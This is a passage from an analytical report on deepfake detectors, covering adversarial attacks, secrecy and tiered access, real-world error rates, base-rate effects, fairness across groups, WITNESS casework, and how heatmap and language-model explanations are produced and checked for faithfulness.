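It is harder to decide how much to disclose about individual verdicts. A tool that marks the manipulated seconds of a clip, as the proposal recommends, shows a fact-checker where to look, but it also shows a forger which part to redo. The distinction between high-level information and manipulation patterns does not settle who should see the marked clip. Young and colleagues face the same difficulty, because they advise against disclosing even confidence scores but also want more work on explaining detectors' predictions, so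 that people rely on them appropriately. Developers could show approved fact-checkers more than they show the public, so how much to explain depends partly on who has access.

### How much secrecy helps in tests

The dilemma paper describes the situation at the end of 2020. Its reasoning applies only while generated media contain detectable traces. In 2026 many still do, including some clips that people cannot distinguish from real footage. Recent experiments show more clearly how well secrecy protects a detector.

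Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five detectors of manipulated faces, the newest of them from 2023. Averaged over three methods, attacks succeeded 85.7% of the time when the attacker had the same model as the defender, and 68.7% when the attacker had a different model trained on the same data. For the strongest method, the success rate fell only from 99.6% to 89.8%. Keeping a detector's design secret therefore helped only a little against an attacker who had the same training data.

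On images from a second dataset, attacks succeeded 53% to 56% of the time. Serrano and colleagues treat this as the case of an attacker who lacks the defender's data, but the evidence is indirect and does not show how well secret training data would protect a detector. They trained all the models on the first dataset, and only the attacked images came from the second. Their measure also counts every attacked image that a detector gets wrong, even if it would have got the image wrong without the attack, and the detectors were already less reliable on the second dataset.

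Developers can also retrain a detector on examples of attacks. In the same experiments, the most successful retraining reduced the attacks' success rate to 1.1% when the attacks closely resembled those used in training. Retraining helped little on the second dataset, and one version increased the success rate from 53% to 66%. Young and colleagues report that attacks' success rate fell from 41% to 2% when Microsoft protected a detector in a similar way, and they expect such measures to stop less sophisticated attackers. Retraining seems to work best against attacks defenders already know about.

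Some attacks work without any knowledge of the detector they defeat. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on fake images that other researchers had designed to fool detectors. One detector that had scored 100% on an ordinary dataset fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the best of the seven reached 81.9%. The images' makers had not tuned them to these seven detectors, so keeping the detectors secret would have made no difference. Some of the errors may come from unfamiliar material rather than the attack, because the ordinary and hostile tests used different pictures.

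Shahjahan and colleagues then changed how the best detector analyses an image, and its accuracy under attack rose to 97.15%. This is a large improvement against existing attacks, but it does not show how the detector would perform against an attacker who has read about the change. The researchers also warn that attackers can adapt to detectors retrained on hostile examples.

Audio detectors have a similar problem. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that attackers can use public benchmarks and models to remove the cues that detectors rely on, and that detectors will eventually fall behind unless developers update them. It recommends using detectors to decide which recordings need further checks, but never relying on them as the main safeguard in high-stakes decisions such as bank transfers. A newsroom that follows this advice loses less when an attacker defeats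 its detector, because it still has other checks.

### Sharing with some people but not everyone

Leibowicz and colleagues propose "goldilocks exposure", which means sharing detectors enough that research can continue and defenders have the tools they need, but not so widely that every forger can test fakes against the best ones.

A small group of trusted developers would share the strongest trained models. Weaker versions would go to civil-society hubs, which would vet journalists and fact-checkers in their networks and give them monitored access with a limit on queries. If an item could do enough harm, a hub would send it to people with better detectors. Hubs would have incentives to admit as many users as possible, but would lose access if they vetted carelessly. The paper adds that users would need training and funding, and that separate forensic services could help newsrooms without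 their own experts.

Five years later, Young and colleagues similarly recommend limiting queries, withholding confidence scores, and giving access only to known partners, so that an adversary cannot use several accounts to get around the query limits. Microsoft has its own proprietary detectors, so restricted access may also benefit it commercially. The report is also cautious about public tools that check for watermarks, the hidden signals that some generators add to their output.

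Restricting access to detectors also slows research, as Leibowicz and colleagues concede. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) says the main problem for its testing system is that many detectors have unpublished code or weights. Without outside tests, a newspaper has to rely on the developer's claims about how well a tool works. Shahjahan and colleagues could examine the seven detectors in their study only because the developers had released the code and trained models. Developers could reduce this problem by letting independent researchers test a hosted model and publish its error rates, though the researchers would learn less about why it fails.

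Others propose relying on frequent updates instead of secrecy. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an open competition in which participants generate media to fool the current detectors. Its developers treat a constant supply of new training data as the main defence, and have released 50,399 images from 78 participants. They tested one fixed version of their detector on 19 public datasets, which shows how well it performed at one moment. The central claim for an open system is that updates arrive faster than attackers can adapt, and this test does not measure that.

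Tiered access may also exclude the people who most need help. In Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, WITNESS says its partners around the world lack timely and reliable tools. It uses the term "detection equity gap" for the difference between what detectors can do and what they deliver to these users. Leibowicz and colleagues recognise that their proposal could leave poorer countries with little access. They note the counterargument that this would still be better than having useless detectors everywhere, but say that developers should aim for equity.

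Open tools have not closed the gap either. Fees keep some users out, and researchers told WITNESS that free or cheap tools tend to become more expensive once many people depend on them. The tools can also be unreliable. In a Mexican case that anlen and Wojciak describe, journalists ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one tool classified the original as manipulated. Through WITNESS's rapid response service, the journalists reached experts with better tools, who came to a firm conclusion. Reaching experts helped these journalists more than free access to weak detectors did, which supports part of the tiered proposal. But a system that gives hubs only the weaker versions will need a fast way to pass cases on.

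Controlled access can also make a detector harder for human rights groups to use. The owner can withdraw access and watch for misuse only if the detector runs on the owner's servers, so users have to send their files there. According to anlen and Wojciak, unclear rules on data storage may deter people from uploading sensitive material, and tools that need a stable internet connection exclude people without one. A detector that works offline would solve both problems, but the owner would have to give users a copy, which could leak. Subsidies, which anlen and Wojciak also recommend, would not remove this conflict.

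Finally, restricting access may not stop strong states. Leibowicz and colleagues agree that adversaries like Nancy could steal a secret detector or build their own version. They argue for restriction because it keeps such methods from reaching people like Paul through free software. Daepp and colleagues' interviews in India and Taiwan are consistent with this, since technical safeguards stopped some amateurs but not skilled users. Restricting access is therefore most useful where amateurs produce much of the harmful material and least useful against foreign intelligence services. It also stops working if someone with Nancy's abilities releases an easy-to-use tool.

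### Who decides on access

In a tiered system, somebody has to decide who gets access, what kind of access they get and how they are chosen. Leibowicz and colleagues raise these questions but don't answer them. They doubt that governments could impose rules on sharing, because earlier attempts to restrict strong encryption software failed. That leaves voluntary agreements among companies, researchers and civil society.

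*Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2026) uses interviews with 23 people to examine how such agreements work. Thirteen worked for organisations that had joined the Partnership on AI's projects on synthetic media, and ten were policymakers. Someone from a media organisation had concluded from Facebook's challenge that it would be "unethical to deploy deepfake detectors", which Leibowicz links to how easily adversaries can evade them. An interviewee from civil society was surprised by how little detection had improved since the challenge. Interviewees still saw detection and provenance methods as the best options available and wanted to improve them.

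Interviewees were less confident about voluntary rules. Several valued them as a quick way to agree on norms that legislators could later adopt. But an industry participant said that commitments "without any teeth" did not lead companies to act, and a policymaker called them "all bogus". An interviewee from civil society had also seen technology companies become less willing to join such efforts. This is a serious problem for tiered access, because the companies with the strongest detectors would have to keep supporting hubs and newsrooms that may criticise them, and a voluntary agreement would let those companies stop at any time.

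Checking a video through a hub can also take too long. One policymaker pointed out that if verification takes four days, the news has moved on and the fake has already had its effect. A reporter could easily lose two days if the hub has to ask a company, and the fake announcement in the election example appeared only two days before the vote. A hub would need staff on call during elections and an agreed deadline for answers.

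Leibowicz works at the Partnership on AI, led both of the projects in the study and was one of the three authors of the dilemma paper. These ties probably made interviewees more candid, but many had already chosen to take part in voluntary governance. All ten policymakers came from North America or Europe, and only three of the other interviewees represented civil society. The study therefore provides little evidence of how a fact-checker in a country without a hub would view access rules.

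## How detectors err in real use, and who bears the errors

A newsroom with access to a detector still needs to know how often the detector will be wrong about the files people send in. Developers usually measure accuracy on test data that resemble the training data, and most detectors do much worse on media from real platforms. The harm from those errors depends on how common fakes are in the material, who appears in it and what language they speak.

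### From test data to real media

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge gave an early measure of this drop in 2020. Competitors trained their detectors on the company's videos of paid actors, and the organisers also tested the detectors on videos from users. Leibowicz and colleagues report that the entry ranked first on Facebook's own videos fell from about 83% accuracy to about 57% on the user videos, where it ranked 905th. The entry that did best on the user videos fell from about 82% to about 65%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

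Nobody had designed the user videos to defeat these detectors, so unfamiliar material was enough to cause the drop. A buyer who had chosen the leader on Facebook's test would have got a tool that 904 other entries beat on real uploads.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, repeated the comparison with newer fakes. They collected media that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit checking service used by journalists and fact-checkers. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of AI generation, and they excluded any item they could not classify as real or fake.

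The team tested three open-source detectors for each type of media. These detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the datasets their developers had used, but between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new collection. The paper reports average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video scores in its table give a fall of about 41%. These percentages understate the loss, because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One image detector fell from 0.98 to 0.53, so it could barely tell real images from fake ones.

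Commercial products did better. The best of the 22 that the team tried correctly classified about 78% of videos, 89% of audio recordings and 82% of images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the labels partly depended on the kind of product under test. When the labellers could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if they heard signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Accuracy alone is also a poor guide. When the best image product called something fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

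Chandra and colleagues also retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector then reached 75% and the best audio detector 86%, close to the commercial products. Much of the commercial advantage may therefore come from more recent training data, which vendors would have to keep renewing to stay ahead.

Some of the remaining errors have causes that a forger can easily exploit. Background music lowered the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by 17.94% and raised the share of fakes they missed by 26.12%. Before retraining, video detectors were 31% less accurate when only some of the faces in a scene were fake. They also performed poorly, even after retraining, when the forger had changed an object or location but not the faces.

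The collection's items are harder to classify than ordinary social media posts, because people mostly submitted items they could not judge themselves. The team also removed images and videos without realistic faces. The scores therefore better reflect how detectors perform on material sent to fact-checkers than on everything posted to a platform.

### Political deepfakes and a trivial rival

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media since 2018, mostly about American politics. The set included cheap fakes and genuine items that people had called fake. The best of 12 academic detectors had an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. Nine commercial tools ranged from 49% to 94% accuracy on images. Four scored below 65%, while several vendors advertised more than 98%.

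The study compared each tool with a rule that calls everything fake. On videos, this rule was right 81.5% of the time, because about four in five of the videos were fake. It scored higher than all three commercial video tools, which were right 77.3%, 75.1% and 44.5% of the time. With so few real videos in the collection, a tool can look accurate even if it labels many of them as fake.

The tools also failed in opposite ways. AI or Not caught 117 of 141 fake videos but wrongly flagged 19 of 32 genuine ones, while Hive Moderation wrongly flagged only three genuine videos but missed 93 fakes. These counts use totals that fit the paper's percentages, because its stated totals do not. One passage in the paper reverses Hive's errors, but the error rate it cites is for fakes accepted as real. The false positive rates are rough because there were so few genuine videos, but the two tools would clearly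 cause different problems for a newsroom.

Hive had the lowest accuracy of the three tools but the highest AUC, which suggests that its threshold was poorly set for this material. Lin and colleagues point out that users can rarely correct this. To choose a better threshold, a newsroom would need similar clips that it already knew to be real or fake, and the right setting might change with the next generator.

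### What the 2026 tests add

Detectors also become less useful as generators improve. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models on about 21,700 images from X. The images came from posts that had attracted Community Notes, the short corrections that users write for misleading posts. Half of the images were AI-generated, and half were genuine but had misleading captions.

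The six systems caught between 41% and 70% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the genuine ones. One specialised detector, RINE, caught 74.69% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39.34% of those from late 2025. The other systems also caught fewer of the newer AI images, but the share of genuine images that the detectors wrongly flagged stayed fairly stable.

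These figures depend on labels that came partly from the wording of the notes and partly from Gemma 3, an AI model from Google. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the labels on AI images and 92% of those on miscaptioned ones. Labelling errors may therefore account for some apparent false positives, but not for most of those at the upper end of the range. One of the systems tested was also a version of Gemma 3. It caught the most fakes, possibly because Gemma 3 had helped to produce the labels.

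Detectors do worse on video. Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors on their crisis videos, which nine generators had made from the opening frames of real footage. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.676 to 0.986 on public datasets but averaged only 0.439 to 0.573 across the new generators. The best detector for one generator was often not the best for another. Google's Gemini model offered little help with the 633 generated videos that had fooled all five human reviewers. Its accuracy, averaged over real and fake clips, was only about 55%.

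Broader training data can reduce the problem. For *Omni-Fake*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million training samples and over 200,000 test samples from generators absent from the training set. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision with the share of fakes caught. On videos of a person talking, an older detector that they had retrained on the new data fell from 86.73 to 71.62 when tested on unfamiliar generators. Their own detector fell from 95.54 to 86.20. Its shortfall from a perfect score of 100 about tripled, but it remained useful.

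Li and colleagues also report that compression, blurring and similar changes lower their detector's score by only a few points. They describe this as a test on unfamiliar generators, but the unaltered baseline in their table equals the detector's average on familiar ones, so it is unclear whether the test combined these changes with unfamiliar generators, as a real upload would.

Researchers at Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS designed a benchmark to keep up with new generators. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* that a test needs a few examples from many generators rather than millions from a few. The first version had 250 images from each of 43 image generators, ten videos from each of 27 video systems, and 40,000 audio clips from 40 voice-generation methods. Microsoft lists the benchmark's latest update as spring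 2026. Such updates follow the advice of Young and colleagues, also at Microsoft, to invest in benchmarks that change over time.

The benchmark paper by Roca and colleagues gives no detector scores in its main text, so it offers a way to test detectors but no evidence of how well they work. Nearly all the items are synthetic, so the benchmark mainly measures missed fakes, and a buyer who wants a false positive rate needs additional genuine footage. Roca and colleagues cannot stop vendors from training on the dataset, so they advise buyers not to use it to judge commercial tools.

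The benchmark's most unusual part is a set of real cases from WITNESS, which experts labelled "likely manipulated", "likely authentic" or "inconsistent". They used "inconsistent" when poor quality, compression or missing language and context kept them from reaching a conclusion. Chandra and colleagues excluded items they could not settle, as did Lin and colleagues, so their error rates leave out some of the cases a fact-checker would find hardest.

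### Why rare fakes produce so many false alarms

Most of a detector's warnings can be wrong even at a false positive rate of 3%, which is far below the 15% to 31% that Chrysidis and colleagues measured.

Suppose a platform scans a million videos, of which 1,000 are synthetic. Its detector flags 90% of the synthetic videos (its sensitivity) and 3% of the genuine ones. It therefore flags 900 synthetic videos and 29,970 genuine ones. Only 2.9% of the 30,870 flagged videos are synthetic (the detector's precision).

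A newsroom uses the same detector on clips that its reporters already doubt, half of which are synthetic. Among 1,000 such clips, the detector flags 450 fakes and 15 genuine clips, so its precision is 96.8%.

| | Platform | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Videos in total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Synthetic videos | 1,000 | 500 |
| Synthetic videos flagged | 900 | 450 |
| Genuine videos flagged | 29,970 | 15 |
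| Precision | 2.9% | 96.8% |
| Share of unflagged videos that are synthetic | 0.01% | 9.3% |

Precision is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)), where s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate. Both columns describe the same detector at different base rates.

A platform that automatically labelled every flagged video in this example would mislabel about 33 genuine videos for each fake it caught. Even if the detector caught every fake, precision would rise only to 3.2%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, one thirty-third of the original. Raising the threshold would bring the rate closer to that figure, but the detector would then miss more fakes.

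Another option is to scan material in which fakes are more common, such as posts that users have reported. The platform could also send every flagged video to a second detector. If that detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, precision would rise to about 47%, although the pair would catch only 81% of the fakes. But detectors trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so precision would rise less.

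The result is worse with measured error rates. In tests by Chrysidis and colleagues, GPT-5-mini had the lowest false positive rate, 15.06%, and caught 55% of the fakes. If one in 1,000 images were fake, fewer than 0.4% of its flags would be correct. Even among image posts with a Community Note, AI-generated images were much less common than miscaptioned ones. If the model checked only those two groups in their actual proportions, about half of its flags would be wrong.

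The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption. Leibowicz and colleagues wrote in 2021 of millions of genuine videos for every synthetic one, and the share of synthetic videos has grown since. If one video in 20 were synthetic, 61% of the example detector's flags would be correct, and some of those would still fall on harmless videos. A platform can therefore use a detector to choose videos for review, but the detector's flags are poor grounds for automatic removal.

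For journalists, a flag is much stronger evidence, if the detector's error rates hold for the clips they receive. A result of "no manipulation found" is weaker evidence. In the newsroom example, 9.3% of the clips that the detector does not flag are synthetic, and with GPT-5-mini's error rates about 35% would be. A newsroom that treated every unflagged clip as authentic would regularly publish fakes.

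Journalists also do not know what share of the doubtful clips they check are synthetic. If only one in ten were, the same detector's precision would be 77%, not 96.8%. Other evidence, such as matching footage, can help them estimate how likely a particular clip is to be fake before anyone runs the detector. The same score should be stronger grounds for calling a clip fake if the clip was already suspicious.

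### Equal error rates for different groups

A detector is fair, as the term is used here, if its error rates are equal across groups. For example, it should flag genuine recordings of Khmer and English speakers as fake equally often, and it should miss fakes equally often in both languages.

The false positive and false negative rates are both necessary because the two kinds of error harm people differently. If a detector flags a genuine recording as fake, the person who filmed it may lose the chance to expose an abuse. A missed fake harms the person it imitates and anyone who believes it. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3% of genuine videos of one group and misses 10% of fakes depicting that group, but wrongly flags 10% and misses 3% for another group. On an even mix of real and fake videos, it is 93.5% accurate for both groups, but genuine videos of the second group are more than three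 times as likely to be rejected.

Even if a detector has the same error rates in every community, its flags can be more reliable in some than in others. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%, precision (the share of flagged videos that are synthetic) is 2.9% in a community where one video in 1,000 is synthetic and 23% where one in 100 is. A platform that treated flags alike in both communities would be wrong about a larger share of flagged videos where fakes are rarer.

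Measurements of actual gaps in accuracy are limited. Chandra and colleagues found that retrained audio detectors were 7.21% less accurate on average for languages other than English. This average combines many languages and both kinds of error, so it does not show whether the detectors labelled more genuine speech as fake or missed more fakes. The drop is also smaller than the one caused by background music, and the non-English recordings may have differed from the English ones in sound quality.

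For images, the same researchers found no statistically significant difference by skin colour. They suspect that the detectors were too inaccurate overall for a gap to show, since accuracy near chance leaves little room for differences between groups. Their result is therefore weak evidence that better image detectors perform equally well across skin colours.

Sample size is another obstacle. A researcher needs about 750 genuine items from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 3% and 6% at the usual significance level. Lin and colleagues had a few dozen genuine items in total, mostly of a small number of American politicians. Large artificial datasets have enough faces for such a comparison, but a gap measured on clean studio footage may not match the gap on compressed phone video.

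anlen and Wojciak report the experience of forensic experts who work with WITNESS. These experts found that the datasets behind popular detectors consisted largely of Caucasian faces, and that detectors were more likely to call content showing other groups fake. This agrees with research that anlen and Wojciak cite on how race and gender in the training data affect performance. But the experts' observations come without error rates, so they indicate a direction for the bias and not its size.

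Developers can respond by adding more varied faces and voices to the training data, or by changing the training so that it penalises differences in error rates between groups as well as overall errors. The detector may then become equally bad for everyone, because developers can also close a gap by making errors more common in the group that had fewer.

Lin and colleagues' results give a rough indication of how training for fairness affects detection performance. Three of their 12 academic detectors came from work on fairness. On images, these three had an average AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the other nine. On videos, the averages were 0.66 and 0.65, and one of the three, PG-FDD, had the highest score of all 12. The three did not do consistently worse than the others, but the detectors also differed in design, so this is not a controlled comparison. The paper does not report error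 rates by group, so its results do not show whether the training made these detectors fairer on real political media.

Making training data more varied can also mean collecting more faces, and anlen and Wojciak warn that large face collections can be used for surveillance, particularly as police forces gain access to databases built for other purposes. Groups underrepresented in today's training data may have good reason not to want their faces included.

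### Cases from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

Benchmarks average results over thousands of files, while much of what is known about detectors outside rich countries comes from individual cases. anlen and Wojciak describe the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS launched in March 2023. Fact-checkers, journalists and civil-society groups send it suspicious media, and forensic experts analyse the files with advanced tools and explain the results. WITNESS drew much of its account of the detection equity gap from this work.

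In Cambodia, a leaked recording seemed to show a former prime minister ordering an assassination. Some detection tools could not analyse it because they did not support Khmer, according to Tech Policy Press. Background noise and heavy compression caused problems for others. A newsroom with a similar recording in English would still have faced the noise, but it would have had more tools to try.

In Ghana, experts examined a suspected deepfake video of a politician and got uncertain results, which they attributed to both strong compression and the politician's dark skin. The case shows that these factors can occur together in the material fact-checkers receive, but one video cannot show how much each contributed. Researchers could investigate this by compressing videos of people with different skin tones by the same amount and comparing the errors.

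In Sudan, a recording of a walkie-talkie transmission appeared to capture military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. Radio changes the frequencies in a voice, and the detectors had been trained on other kinds of recordings, so analysts reported low confidence and reached no conclusion. This was the right response to unfamiliar material, but it left journalists not knowing whether possible evidence of a war crime was authentic.

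In Mexico, public detectors contradicted one another over a picture of President López Obrador with the drug trafficker known as El Chapo, and one rejected an original photograph as fake. This added to public confusion. A journalist who had tried only one tool might have published its mistake without knowing that others disagreed.

A detector's wrong answer is harder to notice than its refusal to answer. anlen and Wojciak describe another false positive, in which online detectors flagged an authentic video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar. One of the Force's own tools made the same kind of error before Ghana's last general election, when it wrongly flagged an audio recording of the president. The Force's human experts caught that mistake, but a fact-checker who uses a public website has no experts to check the result.

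Some detectors also work better for famous people, because they compare a suspicious recording with verified recordings of the same person. This method works well for a president who speaks in public every week, but in a Venezuelan case, experts could not use it for a local journalist because too little public material existed. Better training data would not solve this, because the method needs recordings of that particular person.

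Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. People send files to the Force because the files are suspicious and difficult, and WITNESS chose some of the cases to illustrate problems. The Force's experts have also had clear successes, including one with a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president. The adviser appeared to speak directly to the camera, with clear sound and no background noise, so the video resembled the material on which developers normally test their tools.

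### The TRIED checklist

WITNESS turned this experience into TRIED, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. The proposal draws on cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and has six pillars:

- Tools should work on media as people actually share it, including files with low resolution, heavy compression, background noise or several voices.
- Developers should explain results clearly and state what a tool cannot analyse.
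- The intended users should be able to afford and operate the tool. One fact-checker considered a voice detector unusable because it required knowledge of the programming language Python.
- Developers should consider fairness throughout their work, from the choice of training data to tests by outside teams from different regions and language groups.
- Tools should remain reliable over time. Developers should retest them on old cases, announce updates and withdraw tools that they no longer maintain.
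- Detection should fit into a wider process of verification, with human experts and evidence from outside the file.

The pillars cover failures that a single accuracy figure does not show. A detector could have an excellent AUC and still fail the Cambodian journalists because it rejects Khmer. Improving a detector may also not help people who have already given up on it. Some fact-checkers told WITNESS that they drop a tool after poor results and do not return to it, so they may never learn that an update has fixed the problem.

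TRIED is a checklist drawn from casework and interviews, although it is called a benchmark. Its questions include whether developers tested a tool on real online content before release and how well the tool handles compressed files. It has no test files, pass mark or method for weighing its pillars against each other. Two assessors could disagree about the same detector, and a vendor could answer most of the questions favourably without publishing an error rate.

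The checklist is still useful for deciding what to measure. A fact-checking group could use it to assemble clips in its own languages and from the messaging apps its readers use, then count how many genuine clips a tool flags and how many fakes it misses. A small trial would reveal gross failures, such as a tool that rejects clips in a particular language, but it would be less informative about rare errors. If a tool wrongly flagged three of 100 genuine clips, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 8.5%. At the upper end, a platform scan would produce nearly three times as many false alarms as in the earlier example.

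## How a detector's explanations are produced and tested

A fact-checker who sees only a detector's score, such as 0.83, can accept or ignore it but cannot check it. Under the TRIED checklist, developers should therefore explain results as well as report them. An explanation is anything a detector shows to justify its verdict. Most are either heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the score, or written reasons, such as a sentence about a shadow that falls the wrong way.

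An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the detector's verdict. Suppose a detector flags the fake election announcement because of faint noise across the whole frame, but the text beside the score attributes the verdict to the official's teeth. That explanation is unfaithful, even if the teeth are malformed and a reviewer finds the text convincing, because the detector would have given the same score if the teeth had been perfect.

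### Heatmaps computed from gradients

A detector calculates a score from an image's pixel values. Software can work backwards through that calculation to find each pixel's gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The method needs the image and the detector's internal weights, and it produces a map in which the most influential pixels are brightest.

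Such maps can look like random speckle, so researchers have developed smoother versions. *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors* (Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues, 2022) describes several. SmoothGrad makes copies of a video with small random colour changes and averages their gradients. Integrated Gradients starts from a black video *b*, moves in steps towards the actual video *v*, and adds up the gradients along the way. If *f* is the detector's fake score, the result is (*v* − *b*) × ∫₀¹ ∇*f*(*b* + α(*v* − *b*)) dα. Grad-CAM++ produces a coarser map because it uses the gradients of a late layer in the network, where each value summarises a patch of the image.

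A reviewer who sees a bright spot over the mouth in a heatmap cannot tell whether the detector responded to a blurred edge, an odd colour or a compression mark. Apostolidis, Kaltsios and Mezaris (2026) point out in *Explaining Without Forgetting* that a human expert has to make this interpretation. Computing gradients also requires access to the detector's weights, so a newsroom that uses a hosted detector can see only the heatmaps the detector's owner chooses to provide.

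### Maps made by altering the image

Other methods need only the detector's score. They hide or blur parts of the image, run the detector again and record how the score changes. Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) tested four of these methods alongside Grad-CAM++ in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*.

The method called LIME divides the image into patches, about 50 in this study. It hides random sets of patches, here 2,000 times, and fits a simple equation to the resulting scores:

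score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₀z₅₀

Each z is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if hidden. A patch with a large positive weight w pushed the score towards "fake", so LIME colours it brightly.

RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks, one at a time, and adds the masks together, giving more weight to those that left the score high. SHAP, which comes from game theory, estimates how much each part of the image adds to the score when combined with different sets of the other parts. SOBOL blurs areas by varying amounts and estimates how much of the variation in the score each area accounts for.

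LIME's equation gives each patch a single weight, so it cannot represent a mismatch between patches. For example, a smiling mouth and frowning eyes may each look natural, and the detector may have reacted only to the combination. Hiding parts of a face also creates images unlike anything in the detector's training data, so the hole itself may change the score. Tsigos and colleagues cite earlier research in which crude changes of this kind sometimes made a detector more accurate.

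These methods can explain a hosted detector, but they need many queries. A single LIME map would take 200 days at the limit of ten queries a day used earlier as an example. In practice, the detector's owner would therefore have to produce the map and decide who may see it.

### Reasons written by a language model

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text. When asked whether a picture is real, it produces a verdict and a few sentences of justification. The justification can name a flaw, which a heatmap cannot do. But the model can write a plausible justification without information about what produced the verdict.

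Some deepfake detectors use a language model to explain their results. Apostolidis and colleagues classify these systems by the forensic evidence the language model receives. Some systems give it only the output of a general-purpose image encoder. Others add a forensic component trained as part of the system. Another design runs a separate detector and inserts its score into the prompt. The language model then receives a score such as 0.97 without the evidence behind it, so it has to infer the reasons from the image.

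Their own system, EwF, gives the language model much more information by converting the detector's internal measurements at 64 to 144 locations in the face image into a form the model can process alongside the picture. The researchers then trained the system to explain its verdicts, using DD-VQA, a set of 2,968 face images and 14,782 questions with answers written by people. After training, its verdicts matched the detector's on 88.0% to 98.8% of 242 test images, and its explanations were closer to the human answers than competing systems' explanations were.

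This training teaches the system to give the reasons a person would give, regardless of what the detector measured. In one published example, a human annotator called a nose fake because it lacked pores and fine lines. EwF also called the nose fake, but its stated reason was that the nose was curved. The paper marks the answer as correct because the verdict was right. Apostolidis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how faithfully the explanations reflect the detector's evidence.

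EwF also inherits the detector's mistakes. Before it was trained on explanations, it repeated 82% to 98% of the errors that three of the detectors made on unfamiliar datasets. A reviewer may therefore receive a fluent justification for a false positive.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

If a heatmap is faithful, changing the area it highlights should change the detector's fake score more than changing other areas. Baldassarre and colleagues apply this idea to video with a deletion score. Software hides the pixels that are brightest on the heatmap, then progressively more, and averages the fake score over all the steps. A low average means the fake score fell quickly, which is evidence that the heatmap highlighted pixels that mattered to the detector. SmoothGrad had the lowest deletion score of the methods they compared on their main detector.

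Deleting parts of an image leaves blank areas that can make a detector behave oddly, so Tsigos and colleagues used a small attack instead. In each fake image, they added noise only to the patches that an explanation method ranked highest, and adjusted it over up to 50 steps to push the detector's score towards "real". The more often this fooled the detector, the better the method had located influential patches.

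They used fakes from FaceForensics++, the 2019 collection of manipulated faces, and a detector trained on the same collection. This table gives the detector's accuracy on each type of fake after attacks on the top three patches:

| Explanation method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.8% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 57.1% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 43.2% |
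| RISE | 68.6% | 62.2% | 73.4% | 51.3% |
| SHAP | 45.0% | 63.7% | 54.3% | 34.4% |
| LIME | 24.5% | 48.4% | 55.9% | 19.7% |
| SOBOL | 49.0% | 51.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |

LIME did best in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which also covered attacks on one and two patches. But the design may have favoured LIME, because it ranked the same patches that the researchers attacked, while they had to average the other methods' maps to fit those patches. The researchers also did not attack randomly chosen patches, so it is unclear how much of each drop came from the explanation's choice of patches and how much came from having any three patches to alter.

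The ranking also depends on the test. Tsigos and colleagues ran an older test in which they explained the detector's verdict on the genuine version of an image and then attacked the same areas in the fake. In that test, SOBOL did best on three of the four types of fake, and LIME fell from first to last on the DeepFakes type. They prefer their own version of the test because users want to know why an image was flagged. That is a sensible reason, but a developer cannot conclude that LIME is the most faithful method in general, especially from results on one detector.

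Two members of the team, Apostolidis and Mezaris, later developed EwF with Kaltsios. EwF made explanations easier to read and gave the language model access to the detector's measurements. The researchers scored its explanations by their similarity to human answers, so EwF did not improve the test of faithfulness.

Baldassarre and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps highlight the manipulated part of the image. They copied only the eyes, nose or mouth from a fake video into the matching genuine one, so they knew exactly which pixels were false. They measured how much of the heatmap's weight fell inside the altered region. In the example they show, the share was 18.1%, although the map looks concentrated around the altered features.

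A heatmap with a low share may still be faithful. If the detector compared the false mouth with the genuine eyes, a faithful map would highlight both. Baldassarre and colleagues accept this but argue that users who ask why a video is fake expect to see the altered part. A developer looking for faults in the detector would still want the faithful map.

### Causes that people cannot see

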